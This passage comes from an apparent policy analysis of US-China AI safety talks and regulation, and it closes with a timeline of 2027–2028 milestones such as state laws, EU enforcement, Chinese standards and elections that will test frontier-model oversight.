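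A more practical difficulty is finding people on each side who can do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". It adds that American agencies change leadership every four years. China's counterpart to the Western institutes had no visible staff of its own in 2025. The two countries' diplomats may also want different things from the meetings. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that Beijing treated the 2024 talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

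The parallel approach also does not stop the race. Both countries can improve their tests and still release models too fast for the tests to keep up, which is the problem advocates of pacing want to solve. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and says governments would then have to adapt quickly. The approach's advantage is that either country can start without waiting for the other.

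### Tests in 2027 and 2028

Several dates in the next two years will change the readings or show that they are stuck.

- **January 2027.** The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January. A new Congress meets two days later, and any pre-emption bill that the old one has not passed must start again. California also gets a new governor, who could enforce SB 53 more or less strictly than Newsom.
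- **August 2027.** The European Commission will have had its enforcement powers for a year. A binding order or fine over frontier risk would meet the enforcement threshold. If it has still sent only letters by then, the excuse that investigations take time will be wearing thin.
- **September 2027.** TC260 has published a version of its framework every September since 2024. A fourth version would be weak evidence of a lasting change. A standard that required developers to test for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before filing a model would be strong evidence.
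- **Autumn 2027.** The Communist Party is due to hold its next congress, which chooses the leadership for five years. If Xi stays, the survival indicator will remain untested for China, but the congress report will still show whether loss of control has entered the Party's main statement of priorities.
- **End of 2027.** Britain's G20 presidency ends, and with it the best opportunity for the Manchester Compact. The part to read first will be any section on independent checks. The first AI Plus adoption target also falls due, and officials who are behind may be tempted to loosen safety conditions.
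- **January 2028.** Independent audits begin in Illinois. The first results should show whether developers follow their published frameworks.
- **November 2028.** Americans elect a president, who takes office in January 2029. If federal testing of frontier models is still voluntary and without a basis in statute, the winner could end it as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reporting duty.
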